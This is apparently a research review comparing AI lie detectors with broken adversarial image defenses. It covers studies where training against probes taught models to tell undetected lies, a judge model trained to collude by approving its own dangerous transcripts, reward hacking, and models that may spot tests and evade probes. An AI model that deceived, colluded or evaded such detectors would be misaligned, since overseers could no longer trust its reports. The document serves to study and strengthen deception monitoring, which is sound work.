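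They measured undetected deception, the share of all replies that were lies the detector did not flag. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labeling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

The trend for Llama was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers could do only a few runs at 405 billion parameters. They also scored all the finished models at one strict threshold, whatever threshold they had used in labeling, so the 14% may include lies that the more sensitive labeling threshold would have caught. They used GPT-4o to identify deceptive replies, and its classifications matched people's 86% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

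The improvement may come less from better detection than from larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning begins. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two possible influences on the final rate of undetected deception: how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest replies, and how often the reference model already told such lies. Both mattered, and in 12 of 14 sets of experiments they could not tell which mattered more. With weaker detectors, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, but larger reference models lied less, which more than made up for it. These are correlations, so they don't prove the cause.

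It may also depend on how far training moves the model. The limit of 0.15 is twice the divergence reported for the final training run of the open model Olmo 3, but the most aggressive training may exceed it. The study also covered only training on preferences, which is becoming a smaller part of model training.

### False alarms on unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on the same kind of conversation they used it on, but a developer might have no labeled lies from the task at hand. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also trained detectors on other data, applied them to DolusChat, and set each threshold to catch 90% of the lies. The table shows the share of honest replies that these detectors wrongly flagged.

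| Detector trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, the honesty benchmark | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | – |

The detector's accuracy also depended on which models wrote its training replies. The replies in DolusChat come from other companies' models. A detector trained on them and set to catch a high share of lies flagged more than half of the honest replies written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the detector on the Llama model's own replies mostly fixed this.

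Models trained with detectors from other datasets did not lie much more often, particularly when the detection rate was high. The main problem was the cost of having experts review every honest reply the detector flags.

A cheaper version of the method uses no experts and gives every flagged reply a reward of −1, whether it is a lie or not. In the 2026 study, this worked about as well as the full method, even in a test where the detector flagged up to about half of the honest replies. In Cundy and Gleave's first trials, however, deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, possibly because punishing honest replies gave the reward model extra information about what the detector flags. Those results were preliminary, and the rise may have come largely from a single run.

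### Using the score as a reward

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a detector's score directly into the reward reliably produced honest models on coding tasks if the penalties for triggering the detector and for drifting from the reference model were both large enough.

How the score enters training also affects whether the detector still works afterwards. A developer can treat the score as a plain number and make low-scoring replies more likely. The developer can instead let the gradient pass through the probe, so that training also changes the activations to give the same reply a lower score. The second approach is closer to an attack on an image classifier, because that kind of attack also follows a gradient.

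Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used probes for reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating at the task), harmful output and other things, but not lying. Training with the probes substantially reduced the unwanted behavior. The original probe remained largely reliable if no gradient passed through its score. In the reward hacking experiment, when the gradient did pass through the score, the original probe became much less accurate, although the model cheated less.

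In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe could still find the concept. To fit a new probe for lies, a developer would need new labeled examples from the trained model, which are hard to get because someone has to establish what the model believes. Fel and colleagues also tried taking the probe's score from a frozen copy of the starting model. In their experiment on harmful output, this reduced harm more than updating the probes during training did, at the same level of usefulness, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. Cundy and Gleave's detector also took its input only from the original model.

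### Training a model to lie more detectably

A developer could also use the gradient to make a model's lies easier to detect. The LessWrong post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* tried this in a small experiment. It trained a probe on role-play scenarios, following Apollo Research's method, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the probe more accurate. A KL penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. Without the penalty, the model quickly lost the ability to write coherent text.

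The probe became better at detecting lies in new role-play scenarios but worse at detecting deception from other kinds of prompts. The author gave five-to-one odds that the training had strengthened some feature of the role-play data unrelated to deception.

This was a learning project on one model, and the probe was useless on the insider-trading scenarios even before the extra training. Halving the size of the adapter (the small set of added parameters that the training adjusted) recovered some of the lost accuracy on other kinds of deception, but accuracy never returned to its original level.

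## The arguments over whether lie detectors will repeat the pattern

Training with a lie detector has produced honest models under some settings and evasive ones under others. Whether lie detectors will fail as image defenses did therefore depends on which settings developers choose and how similar the two problems are, and researchers disagree about both.

### Why the pattern might repeat

Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, divide an AI project into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. A lie detector is a helper. Their best guess is that a moderately well-funded attacker can exploit any current machine learning system that does a nontrivial task, including helpers. A helper can also be exploited without a human attacker, because a main system trained to win the helper's approval will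 tend to learn behavior that the helper approves by mistake.

Making a system more capable does not seem to remove its vulnerability to adversaries. Gleave and colleagues describe an adversary trained against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The adversary used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version 97% of the time.

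How much risk a helper faces depends on how it is used. Gleave and colleagues rate the risk as high when the helper supplies the reward and low to medium when it only audits the finished system, though these ratings are subjective. Even an auditing tool comes under some pressure if its result leads a developer to stop a training run or change the settings. After one failed check, a company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon an expensive model. If every attempt produces a deceptive model and the check has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes is 5% after one attempt and about 40% after ten.

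In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini worries that the success of an attack is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. He asked his audience of alignment researchers what function would return 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said he did not know how to write one. An automated attack would also need a measure of whether it is getting closer to success. Carlini said he could find out in two days whether an image defense works, and that he did not think anyone in the world could do this for a language model defense.

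This problem applies only partly to lie detectors. The detector's score is a number, so an attacker can measure exactly how far an attack has lowered it, but it is hard to establish that the low-scoring reply is still a lie.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) extends the complaint to the language models that researchers often use to judge whether an attack on another model has worked. An attack that fools the defense may also fool the judge, and the attack is then counted as a failure. A defense that uses the same judge internally would look perfect by definition. Lie detection studies run a similar risk when a language model labels the replies, because a lie that fools both the detector and the labeler is recorded as an honest reply. GPT-4o labeled the replies in the tests of SOLiD on larger models, although the prompts in those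 tests contained the relevant facts.

Some researchers hope to do better by reading a model's internal representations. Rando and colleagues reply that similar methods detected altered images until newer attacks defeated them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the pattern has carried over to language models. It tested 12 defenses meant to stop people from drawing harmful answers out of a model or hijacking it with planted instructions. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers for the majority of them had reported attack success rates near zero. In these tests people attacked a fixed model, which is closer to attacking an image classifier than to training a model with a lie detector.

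### Why it might not

The main argument that lie detectors will not repeat the pattern also comes from FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, its deception team argues that a model that lies strategically has to keep track of the truth to keep its story consistent, and that post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, has difficulty building entirely new representations. The team also trusts probes in ordinary reinforcement learning because suppressing representations makes a model less capable and because training puts pressure mainly on the model's outputs. In its own experiments, where rewards were based on checkable answers, the team reports surprisingly little optimization against probes, contrary to what some earlier work suggested.

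Their other argument is that a linear probe cannot collude, because it is a weighted sum and has no goals for another system to appeal to. A language model acting as a judge might have its own reasons to let a lie pass. To show the danger, the team trained a model that judged safety accurately in nearly all cases but always approved certain dangerous transcripts it had written itself.

This is true, but the adversarial image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had no goals either. They failed because an attacker could find inputs that they scored wrongly.

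The argument from representations is stronger, but it supports only the claim that the information is in the model, and a probe can still fail to detect it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the directions that represent truth in a model range from general ones to ones specific to a single kind of statement, and that post-training rearranges them. Post-training moved sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of untruth, and probes trained on facts then failed on sycophancy, and vice versa. Training a probe on every kind of statement still produced a common direction. FAR.AI's premise therefore looks right in this case, but a developer who relied on the factual probe would have missed the sycophancy.

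The argument also assumes ordinary training, in which the reward does not include a lie detector. Cundy and Gleave's probe read only the original model's activations, but when the detectors were weaker, the trained model still learned to change what it wrote so that its lies went undetected. A model can therefore depend heavily on its representations and still find wording that a probe scores as honest.

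FAR.AI's team acknowledges further weaknesses. A linear probe can find only information the model stores linearly, it may pick out the wrong feature, and it may generalize less well than a language model with broad knowledge of the world. The team would like to use lie detectors in training one day but says the research is not yet advanced enough.

After Carlini's talk, Gleave raised the possibility that text is easier to defend than images, and Carlini conceded that it might be a lot easier. An image can have a million continuous values, whereas a text has perhaps a thousand words, each from about 100,000 possible tokens.

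Text is harder to attack because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, which makes gradients much less useful for finding attacks. The number of possible inputs does not explain the advantage. A thousand tokens allow 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different texts, while a CIFAR-10 photograph with ε = 8/255 allows at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions, and larger photographs allow far more than that. The lack of tiny changes protects a detector from users who write prompts, but it gives less protection during training, which adjusts billions of continuous parameters. Carlini also thought that even if defending text turned out to be easier, checking the defense would be harder.

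Gleave and colleagues did not regard failure as certain either. In 2023 they gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They took hope from cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades, but cryptographers still believe the standard adopted in 2001 is secure. However, cipher designers can define exactly what counts as a break, and Carlini complains that alignment researchers can't.

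### The two problems point by point

The table compares attacking an image classifier with training a language model on a reward that partly depends on a lie detector's verdict. The last column shows which field is easier for the defender.

| | Attack on an image classifier | Training with a lie detector | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | An attacker who wants a mistake | The developer's own training process | Lie detector |
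| What may change | The pixels of one image | The model's weights, and through them every reply | Image classifier |
| Feedback | Usually the exact gradient | Usually a score for each reply | Lie detector |
| Number of tries | As many as the attacker can afford | Very many replies, but few full training runs | Unclear |
| Limit on the change | A fixed bound, ε | A penalty for drifting from a reference model | Image classifier |
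| True label | Usually obvious to anyone who looks | Depends on what the model believes | Image classifier |
| Keeping a detector out | Impossible if the attacker knows everything | Possible if its verdicts don't steer training | Lie detector |

The most important difference is probably who is optimizing against the defense. An image attacker gains nothing when the classifier is right, so the defense has to withstand every attack, whereas a model in training can also earn reward by being honest. The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that training tends to take the easiest route. The detector has to be very robust if fooling it is the only way to earn a high reward, but if honesty also earns a good reward, fooling the detector only has to be harder than being honest. A developer can therefore make a mediocre detector safer by rewarding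 honest answers, which someone defending an image classifier can't do. This advantage shrinks when raters prefer a convincing lie to the truth, as in Cundy and Gleave's setup.

Changing a model's weights is more dangerous than changing an image's pixels, because it affects everything the model says later. Gleave and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a model does not directly control its own weights. But the model can influence them through the data it generates during training, and training may produce a model that fools the detector even if the model is not trying to.

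Training usually uses the detector's score instead of its gradient, which slows the search, but attacks that use only scores have broken image defenses too. The number of tries is hard to compare because a training run scores many more replies than AutoAttack makes queries per image, but spreads them over many different questions. Full training runs are expensive, so developers repeat them far less often than an attacker restarts an attack.

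A drift penalty differs from ε because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If training perfectly maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, it multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If we ignore detected lies, Cundy and Gleave's rewards of 2 for an undetected lie and 1 for the truth multiply the odds of an undetected lie by e^(1/β). That factor is about 7 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

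Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie in 1% of its replies. After training, the share is about 7% with β = 0.5 and more than 99% with β = 0.1. If the reference model tells such a lie only once in a million replies, the share after training with β = 0.1 is about 2%. These figures are only a guide, because real training does not reach this optimum and learns from an imperfect reward model. But they show how much the protection depends on the reference model's honesty.

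Uncertainty about which statements are lies could make the record of lie detectors look better than it is. Cooney and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes many earlier results, good and bad, difficult to interpret. If a detector misses a supposed lie, its designers can reply that the model believed what it said, and sometimes they will be right. Clear-cut breaks may be rarer for this reason alone, so a shortage of them would be weak evidence that the detectors work.

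### Can a developer hold a detector back?

Many safety researchers want to keep some detectors out of training to use as an independent test. Commenters raise this as their main objection to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. If a developer trains against a model's internals and the bad behavior disappears, the model may have improved, or it may now hide the behavior from the detector. The developer could tell which happened only by using a detector that played no part in training.

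The post's author replies that "model internals" covers many tools, and losing one does not mean losing the rest. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. The author worries more about refitting the probe repeatedly during training, because the model may learn to evade each new version until no simple probe can find the information. If the probe stays fixed during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. One commenter, however, thinks reinforcement learning may teach the model a general way to avoid probes, rather than a trick that works on one, because no gradient passes through the probe.

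The results of Fel and colleagues support the author's view so far, since a newly fitted linear probe could still find the concept in most of their settings. But they did not test lying. The author treats these as open questions and does not yet trust any existing lie detector, so there may not be a working test to protect.

A held-out detector may not be independent of the one used in training. In the history of adversarial examples, images that fooled a copy of a detector usually fooled the original too, and images made to evade one defense often evaded others. Two probes fitted to similar lies in the same model may likewise share mistakes. A held-out detector is more useful if it works differently or learned from different data, and if the developer consults it rarely.

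### What a certificate would have to cover

For a lie detector used during training, the equivalent of an image classifier's certificate would have to guarantee that the detector flags every statement a model could make that contradicts what the model believes. That guarantee would have to hold for every set of weights that training could produce.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) made a start on the first part in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They point out that certificates for altered inputs do not carry over directly to training, because training changes the parameters at every step. Their method keeps a range for each parameter instead of a single value. At each step, it calculates how far any permitted change to the training data could move the gradient, and widens the ranges to match. A prediction is certified if it stays the same for all parameters within the final ranges.

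The ranges can be much too wide. In a small example, Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with 10 parameters on 128 data points, any one of which might have the wrong label. Their fastest method took 2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. Their most precise method took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3, so the fastest method overestimated the possible movement by a factor of about 22. They also certified larger models, including neural networks, but found that adding parameters generally weakened the guarantee.

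*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies generated text in a different way. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on the next token. Someone who alters k training examples can corrupt at most k models. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two, so the winner can't change if the gap is at least 2k + 1. For example, if the leading token has 70 votes and the runner-up has 20, altering 24 training examples can't change the winner.

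For an AI agent's calls to software tools, this method guaranteed that someone who altered up to 0.5% of the data could not cause particular harmful outputs. For models trained on preferences, it guaranteed that the first eight tokens would not change. It is slow because many models have to run for each reply.

Both methods protect against an outsider who tampers with a limited part of the data. But when a model learns to evade a lie detector, it learns from the ordinary training signal rather than from tampered data, and all of that signal may push it toward evasion.

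*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes earlier research that certified the weights directly, by computing regions around them within which a network's prediction cannot change. The paper calls a related set of bounds pessimistic. A drift penalty would not keep a model inside such a region, because it limits changes in the probabilities of replies rather than how far the weights move.

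All of these certificates guarantee that an answer stays the same, which may be the wrong goal for a lie detector. A slightly altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda, so its label should not change. But training can turn a lie into a sincere belief, and a correct detector then has to change its verdict. Certifying that it does so would require a formal definition of belief, and researchers still disagree about how to test for belief in practice.

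A developer could simplify the problem by freezing the detector and applying it to a frozen copy of the original model that processes every reply, as Cundy and Gleave did. The detector would then be a fixed function of the text, so the certificate would no longer have to account for changes to the model's weights. But a certificate for inputs covers only those close to a given input, and a lie that escapes the detector need not resemble any lie it has caught.

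### Can any probe capture truth?

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no probe can capture truth in general, whatever its training data. The argument uses a sentence stating that the probe will score that same sentence as false. If the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. This adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of its own truth.

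Jansma tried this on a small probe for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on 120 sentences, the probe was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences showed no sensible pattern, but it correctly handled "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without being paradoxical.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only partly. A sentence stating that it is not true can consistently receive 0.5, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But a sentence stating that its own score is below 0.5 brings the paradox back, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false.

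The argument works against a probe that is supposed to classify every sentence correctly. A lie detector has a different task, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a model states, "The detector will flag this statement as a lie." If the model believes this, it is being honest, so a perfect detector does not flag the statement, and the model is mistaken. If the model does not believe it, the statement is a lie and a perfect detector flags it, which makes the statement true, like the prisoner's lie in Sartre's story. Neither case contains a contradiction. The paradox returns only if the model knows its own beliefs and knows that the detector is perfect, because it then could not settle on a belief about the statement.

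Jansma's argument also does not show that truth probes are inaccurate on ordinary statements, and Jansma accepts that they work surprisingly well in simple cases. A model could hide a failed test from its user without using a paradox. But the argument is a reason not to treat a probe's output as the final authority on what is true.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more general limit. If a language model can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No algorithm can decide the truth of every statement in arithmetic, so no program can perfectly filter out the false ones. Amer, Kinczel and Long warn against extending this result to lie detectors just because "deception" sounds similar. Extending it would first require a precise definition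 of the property the detector is meant to recognize.

Their theorem does not even imply that errors are common. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of outputs covers, say, 99% of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden one through, and it wrongly blocks less than 1% of the model's output. Such a filter always exists, although there may be no general method for building it. For the imperfect filters people can build, Amer and colleagues add that a low average error does not limit the harm once an adversary chooses the outputs.

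## Evaluation standards that carry over to lie detectors

By 2019, researchers had broken so many image defenses that Carlini and colleagues wrote a guide to testing them. Every item on their checklist would have exposed a flaw in several published tests. They warned against following the list blindly, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses, such as the adversarially trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, did not. Popovic and colleagues later found a defense that passed the separate checklist for gradient masking and still masked its gradients.

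The six rules in the guide that matter most for lie detectors are to state the threat model, assume the opponent knows the defense, test the defense with adaptive attacks, check that those attacks work, report worst-case results, and release the code.

### The threat model and what the opponent knows

Without a threat model, either no experiment could refute the claim that a defense works, or almost any experiment could. "This probe detects lies" has the same problem. To be testable, a claim about a lie detector needs to specify where the pressure on the detector comes from (a user's prompts, a training reward or a developer's choice among models), what may change, how many attempts the claim covers and how many lies may get through. An invented example might read, "If the detector catches 95% of lies before training and the drift penalty β is at least 0.5, fewer than 5% of the trained model's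 replies will be undetected lies."

The two studies of SOLiD, by Cundy and Gleave and by Hollinsworth and colleagues, come closest to this. They reported the rewards, the detection rates and the limits on drift, so another team could repeat the training and check the result. Cooney and colleagues limited their claims differently, stating that they did not train any model against their detectors. If someone later trained a model to evade their probes, the result would be useful but would not refute their paper. Carlini and colleagues hold critics of image defenses to the same standard, and do not count an attack outside the stated threat model as a break.

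The standards also allow a defender to keep a little information secret, just as cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep their keys secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A detector that a developer holds back from training is this kind of secret, and is easy to replace if the developer can quickly fit a new probe that doesn't share the old one's mistakes. How much of the secret leaks depends on how often the detector's verdicts influence the model. Each yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information, so ten audits reveal at most ten bits, while a training run that uses the verdicts on 100,000 replies could reveal up to 100,000.

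Most tests of lie detectors do not involve an opponent who knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner ran such tests on detectors of adversarial images in 2017, but only to show that some failed even against unaware attackers. They later regretted not making this purpose clear and discouraged other researchers from citing their paper to justify such tests.

### Adaptive tests and how to check them

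In his 2019 talk, Carlini told researchers that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack. Held-out lies can test whether a detector generalizes, but nobody has chosen them to defeat that detector. The July 2026 contest organized by Cadenza Labs and its partners has this limitation, since nine independent teams produced the lies in advance. The tests by Cooney and colleagues and by Hopkins and colleagues have it too.

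The SOLiD studies were partly adaptive, because the training responded to the detector's verdicts. But they used ordinary preference training, which nobody had tuned to find the detector's weak points. Tramèr and colleagues went further with the thirteen image defenses they tested. For each one, they read the paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, built an attack around their best guess, and revised it after each attempt. Lie detectors need to be tested the same way, by people who want them to fail.

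A failed attack is evidence for a defense only if the attack could have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and testing any new attack on a defense that is already broken. Both checks apply to lie detectors. If training a model against a detector for twice as long produces more undetected lies, the original run was too short. And if a team's method can't evade a probe known to be weak, its failure against a better probe is little evidence that the better probe is robust.

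Lie detection tests also need checks on the data, such as removing the evidence from the replies to see whether the detector's score falls to chance. EleutherAI (2026) did this with identical "I don't know" replies, and further checks supported its explanation that judges infer what the suspect knows from what they know themselves. When one model did not know an answer, the other did not know it either about 96% of the time, compared with a base rate of roughly 23%. Among questions where the judge's own knowledge was the same, the judge could no longer tell lies from honest replies significantly better than chance.

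Another check is to ask a model whether the test prompts look like ones it would meet in real use. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models this about MASK prompts and prompts from real software developers. All the models except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. A model's answers to a scenario it finds artificial may reveal little about how it lies when it takes the situation to be real. Smith and colleagues caution that asking the question may make a model suspicious of prompts it would otherwise have accepted.

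### Worst cases and working code

Suppose researchers test a detector on 100 lies, each told in five different ways. The detector misses a different 20 lies in each version, so it catches 80% each time. But every lie gets past it in one of the five versions, so a model that finds the right version for each lie is never caught. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to take the worst result for each input across attacks and then average over the inputs, instead of reporting the average for the single most effective attack.

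Under this standard, a lie counts as caught only if the detector catches every version of it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* comes closest to meeting it, since it reported the full range of a probe's scores across 14 prompts. One of FAR.AI's probes caught nearly all of a model's false denials to business customers but did badly on the same denials to users on the free plan, which an average would hide.

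Lie detection researchers already follow the rule on releasing code fairly well. The rule exists because rebuilding someone else's defense from its description is slow. When Athalye and colleagues examined the 2018 defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact model they tested and a script that runs the whole defense in one line. The AI Security Institute's *lie_detectors* package comes close, since it loads a trained probe and its threshold in a few lines. Hopkins and colleagues released their datasets, EleutherAI released its best detectors and its 28 tests, and the contest rules required all entries to be open source.

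Cooney and colleagues could find the threshold error in Apollo's 2025 experiment only because Apollo had released its code. Carlini and colleagues say that later papers should cite the corrected result for a defense, not the original claim. FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception*, written before the correction, states that simple probes catch 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but a paper written now should give the corrected figure.

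### Evidence of belief

An image test does not require evidence of what the classifier believes, but a test of a lie detector does. Cooney and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence and consider none of them sufficient by itself:

- **Behavior:** what the model says or does in other situations, such as the French word endings it chooses when it believes the user is a woman. Researchers can accidentally plant the belief while testing for it, for example by writing the start of the model's answer and including part of the fact.
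- **Internals:** what the model's activations seem to represent. The tools for reading them are not yet reliable enough to settle the matter.
- **Origin:** how the model acquired the belief, for example from a prompt or from training. A model may not fully accept an implausible claim in a prompt.

Labels also have to match the definition of a lie. Hopkins and colleagues used the usual definition, but they told GPT-5, which assigned the final labels, to also count omissions, half-truths and technically true but misleading statements as lies. A detector that correctly ignored these would seem to be missing lies.

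Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with a human annotator's on about ten examples per category. The two agreed on all the sycophancy examples, but on only 70% of the unfaithful reasoning examples and 60% of the game examples. These percentages are rough because there were so few examples, but a perfect detector might score well below 100% on such labels.

### False alarms when lies are rare

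Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, and a fair test requires choosing it before seeing the results. On Iris, the easier of the contest's two validation sets, the organizers' text-reading judge had an AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.821. The organizers ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC, which allowed a team to lead without a usable threshold. Cooney and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, without using the lies in the test.

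A false positive rate of 1% can be far too high. By the corrected figures, Apollo's probe catches 73.2% of lies at that rate. If a detector with the same accuracy monitored a million responses that included 1,000 lies, it would flag 732 lies and 9,990 honest responses, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.07%. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer lies, so in practice the rate would have to be even lower.

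It takes many honest samples to show that a detector has such a low false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 300 honest samples. So if a detector raises none in 300, researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest samples without a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.07% takes about 4,300.

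The samples also have to be independent and resemble the replies the detector will be used on. Three thousand replies to the same ten prompts provide much less evidence than replies to 3,000 different prompts. Many test sets are too small to support strong claims. Cooney and colleagues' test set for hidden beliefs about gender has 80 control questions, which the models should answer honestly. If a detector raised no false alarms on one model's 80 answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

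### Unseen lies, plain readers and a detector in reserve

One overall score can hide a serious weakness. If a detector catches 95% of 900 lies about facts but only 10% of 100 lies about the model's own goals, its overall detection rate is still 86.5%. Researchers therefore need to report results for each type of lie separately and test detectors on types that were not in the training data. Hopkins and colleagues did both, and found that their detectors generalized poorly when trained on half of the categories and tested on the other half.

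*Among Us* (2025) reports a better result. Language models played a social deduction game in which some players secretly work against the rest. The probes were trained on examples in which a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the game, they consistently reached an AUROC above 0.95, even when they read only the deceptive statement and not the reasoning before it. However, the game gives some players a reason to deceive, much as the training prompts did, so these lies may be easier to detect than those of a model that hides a goal from its training.

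A test set that works for one model may not suit another. Gemma, for example, gave wrong answers that were openly deliberate. Smith and colleagues suggest reading some of each model's replies before reusing a test set.

A detector that reads a model's internals should also beat a judge that reads only the text. EleutherAI's two final entries share most of their method, so they allow a fairly direct comparison. Access to internals raised average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945 and balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890. These gains are modest, though the one in balanced accuracy could matter in practice.

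The choice of judge matters too. In the first week of the contest, a text-only entry from a team called yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, higher than every entry that used model internals. The organizers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. A developer isn't bound by that rule, so a fair test would compare a probe with the best judge the developer could afford to run.

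A developer who has trained with one detector also needs a second, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. The developer should not use the second detector to label replies, set rewards or choose the final model.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

How strict a test needs to be depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two aims, which they call the weak hope and the strong hope.

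| | Weak hope | Strong hope |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One auditing tool among several | High-confidence claims about what a model believes |
| What the detector may respond to | Anything that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehavior | Lying itself |
| What the test must establish | That the model behaves badly | That the model believes the opposite of what it states |
| Reliability needed | Moderate | High enough to support a safety argument |

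The case for settling for the weak hope is that developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behavior, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware of it, and so deny the goal without lying. Even a perfect lie detector would miss such a goal, so auditors have to look for bad behavior directly anyway.

The case for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may need to know their own goals to pursue a plan across many separate conversations. Auditors who see such a model do one harmful thing may not be able to tell whether it was a mistake. Evidence that the model also believes it has a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

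An example of a claim under the strong hope is that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. A detector's error rates alone can't establish this, because the answer also depends on how likely the belief was beforehand. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model believes it has the goal. The model denies it, and a detector with the corrected Apollo figures does not flag the denial. The probability falls to

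0.268 / (0.268 + 0.99) ≈ 21%

Here 0.268 is the chance that the detector misses a lie, and 0.99 is the chance that it passes an honest denial. The detector would have to miss no more than about 5% of such lies to bring the probability below 5%. If the developer's starting estimate had been 10%, the same detector would reduce it to about 3%, but most of that confidence would come from the starting estimate. Asking the question again would help little if the detector kept missing the lie for the same reason.

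These numbers also hold only if the detector works as well on lies about hidden goals as it did on role-playing, and the tests on trained liars contradict that. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far from achievable and the weak hope plausible. Their best detector that did not read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, even on prompted lies and after extensive tuning.

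The strong hope is still modest by the standards of computer security. In his 2019 talk, Carlini noted that cryptographers aim to keep an attack's chance of success at 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. A 5% chance of being wrong is about 2⁻⁴.

### Detector builders against independent challengers

Cooney and colleagues propose gathering the missing evidence through contests between two teams. The challengers prepare conversations, some of which contain lies, and may train models for this purpose. The builders must find the lies without flagging too many honest statements. To test the weak hope, the challengers only have to show that their models misbehave, and the detector succeeds if it helps catch the misbehavior. To test the strong hope, the challengers must also prove what the models believe.

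The share of lies that the builders miss is useful as a cautious estimate only if the contest is at least as hard for them as real use would be. Cooney and colleagues identify three problems with this:

- The challengers can use only lies whose underlying beliefs they can prove. A belief that several methods can reveal may also be easier for one more method to find.
- A model might recognize the contest as a test and lie more detectably than it would in real use.
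- The challengers have far less computing power and data than a company that trains a leading model, so they may put less pressure on the detector.

The challengers could partly make up for their smaller resources by training models directly against the detector and by trying many kinds of models, but nobody knows how much this would help. Cooney and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about the second problem. They think the challengers may be able to train a model not to hold back during the test, because a detector's score is easy to measure.

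EleutherAI suggests running future contests like the one in July 2026 in rounds of about two weeks and publishing the winning methods after each round, so that teams can build on one another's ideas. If the teams preparing the lies could also revise them after each round, the contest would become an adaptive test.

### What does not carry over

Image researchers can compare defenses because they agree on a limit for how much an attack may change an image, such as ε = 8/255. Lie detection has no natural equivalent, because even a small KL divergence from the reference model can leave room for harmful changes in a few important replies. The best available substitute is a curve that plots the share of undetected lies against drift from the reference model, just as Carlini and colleagues ask for accuracy to be reported at every size of change.

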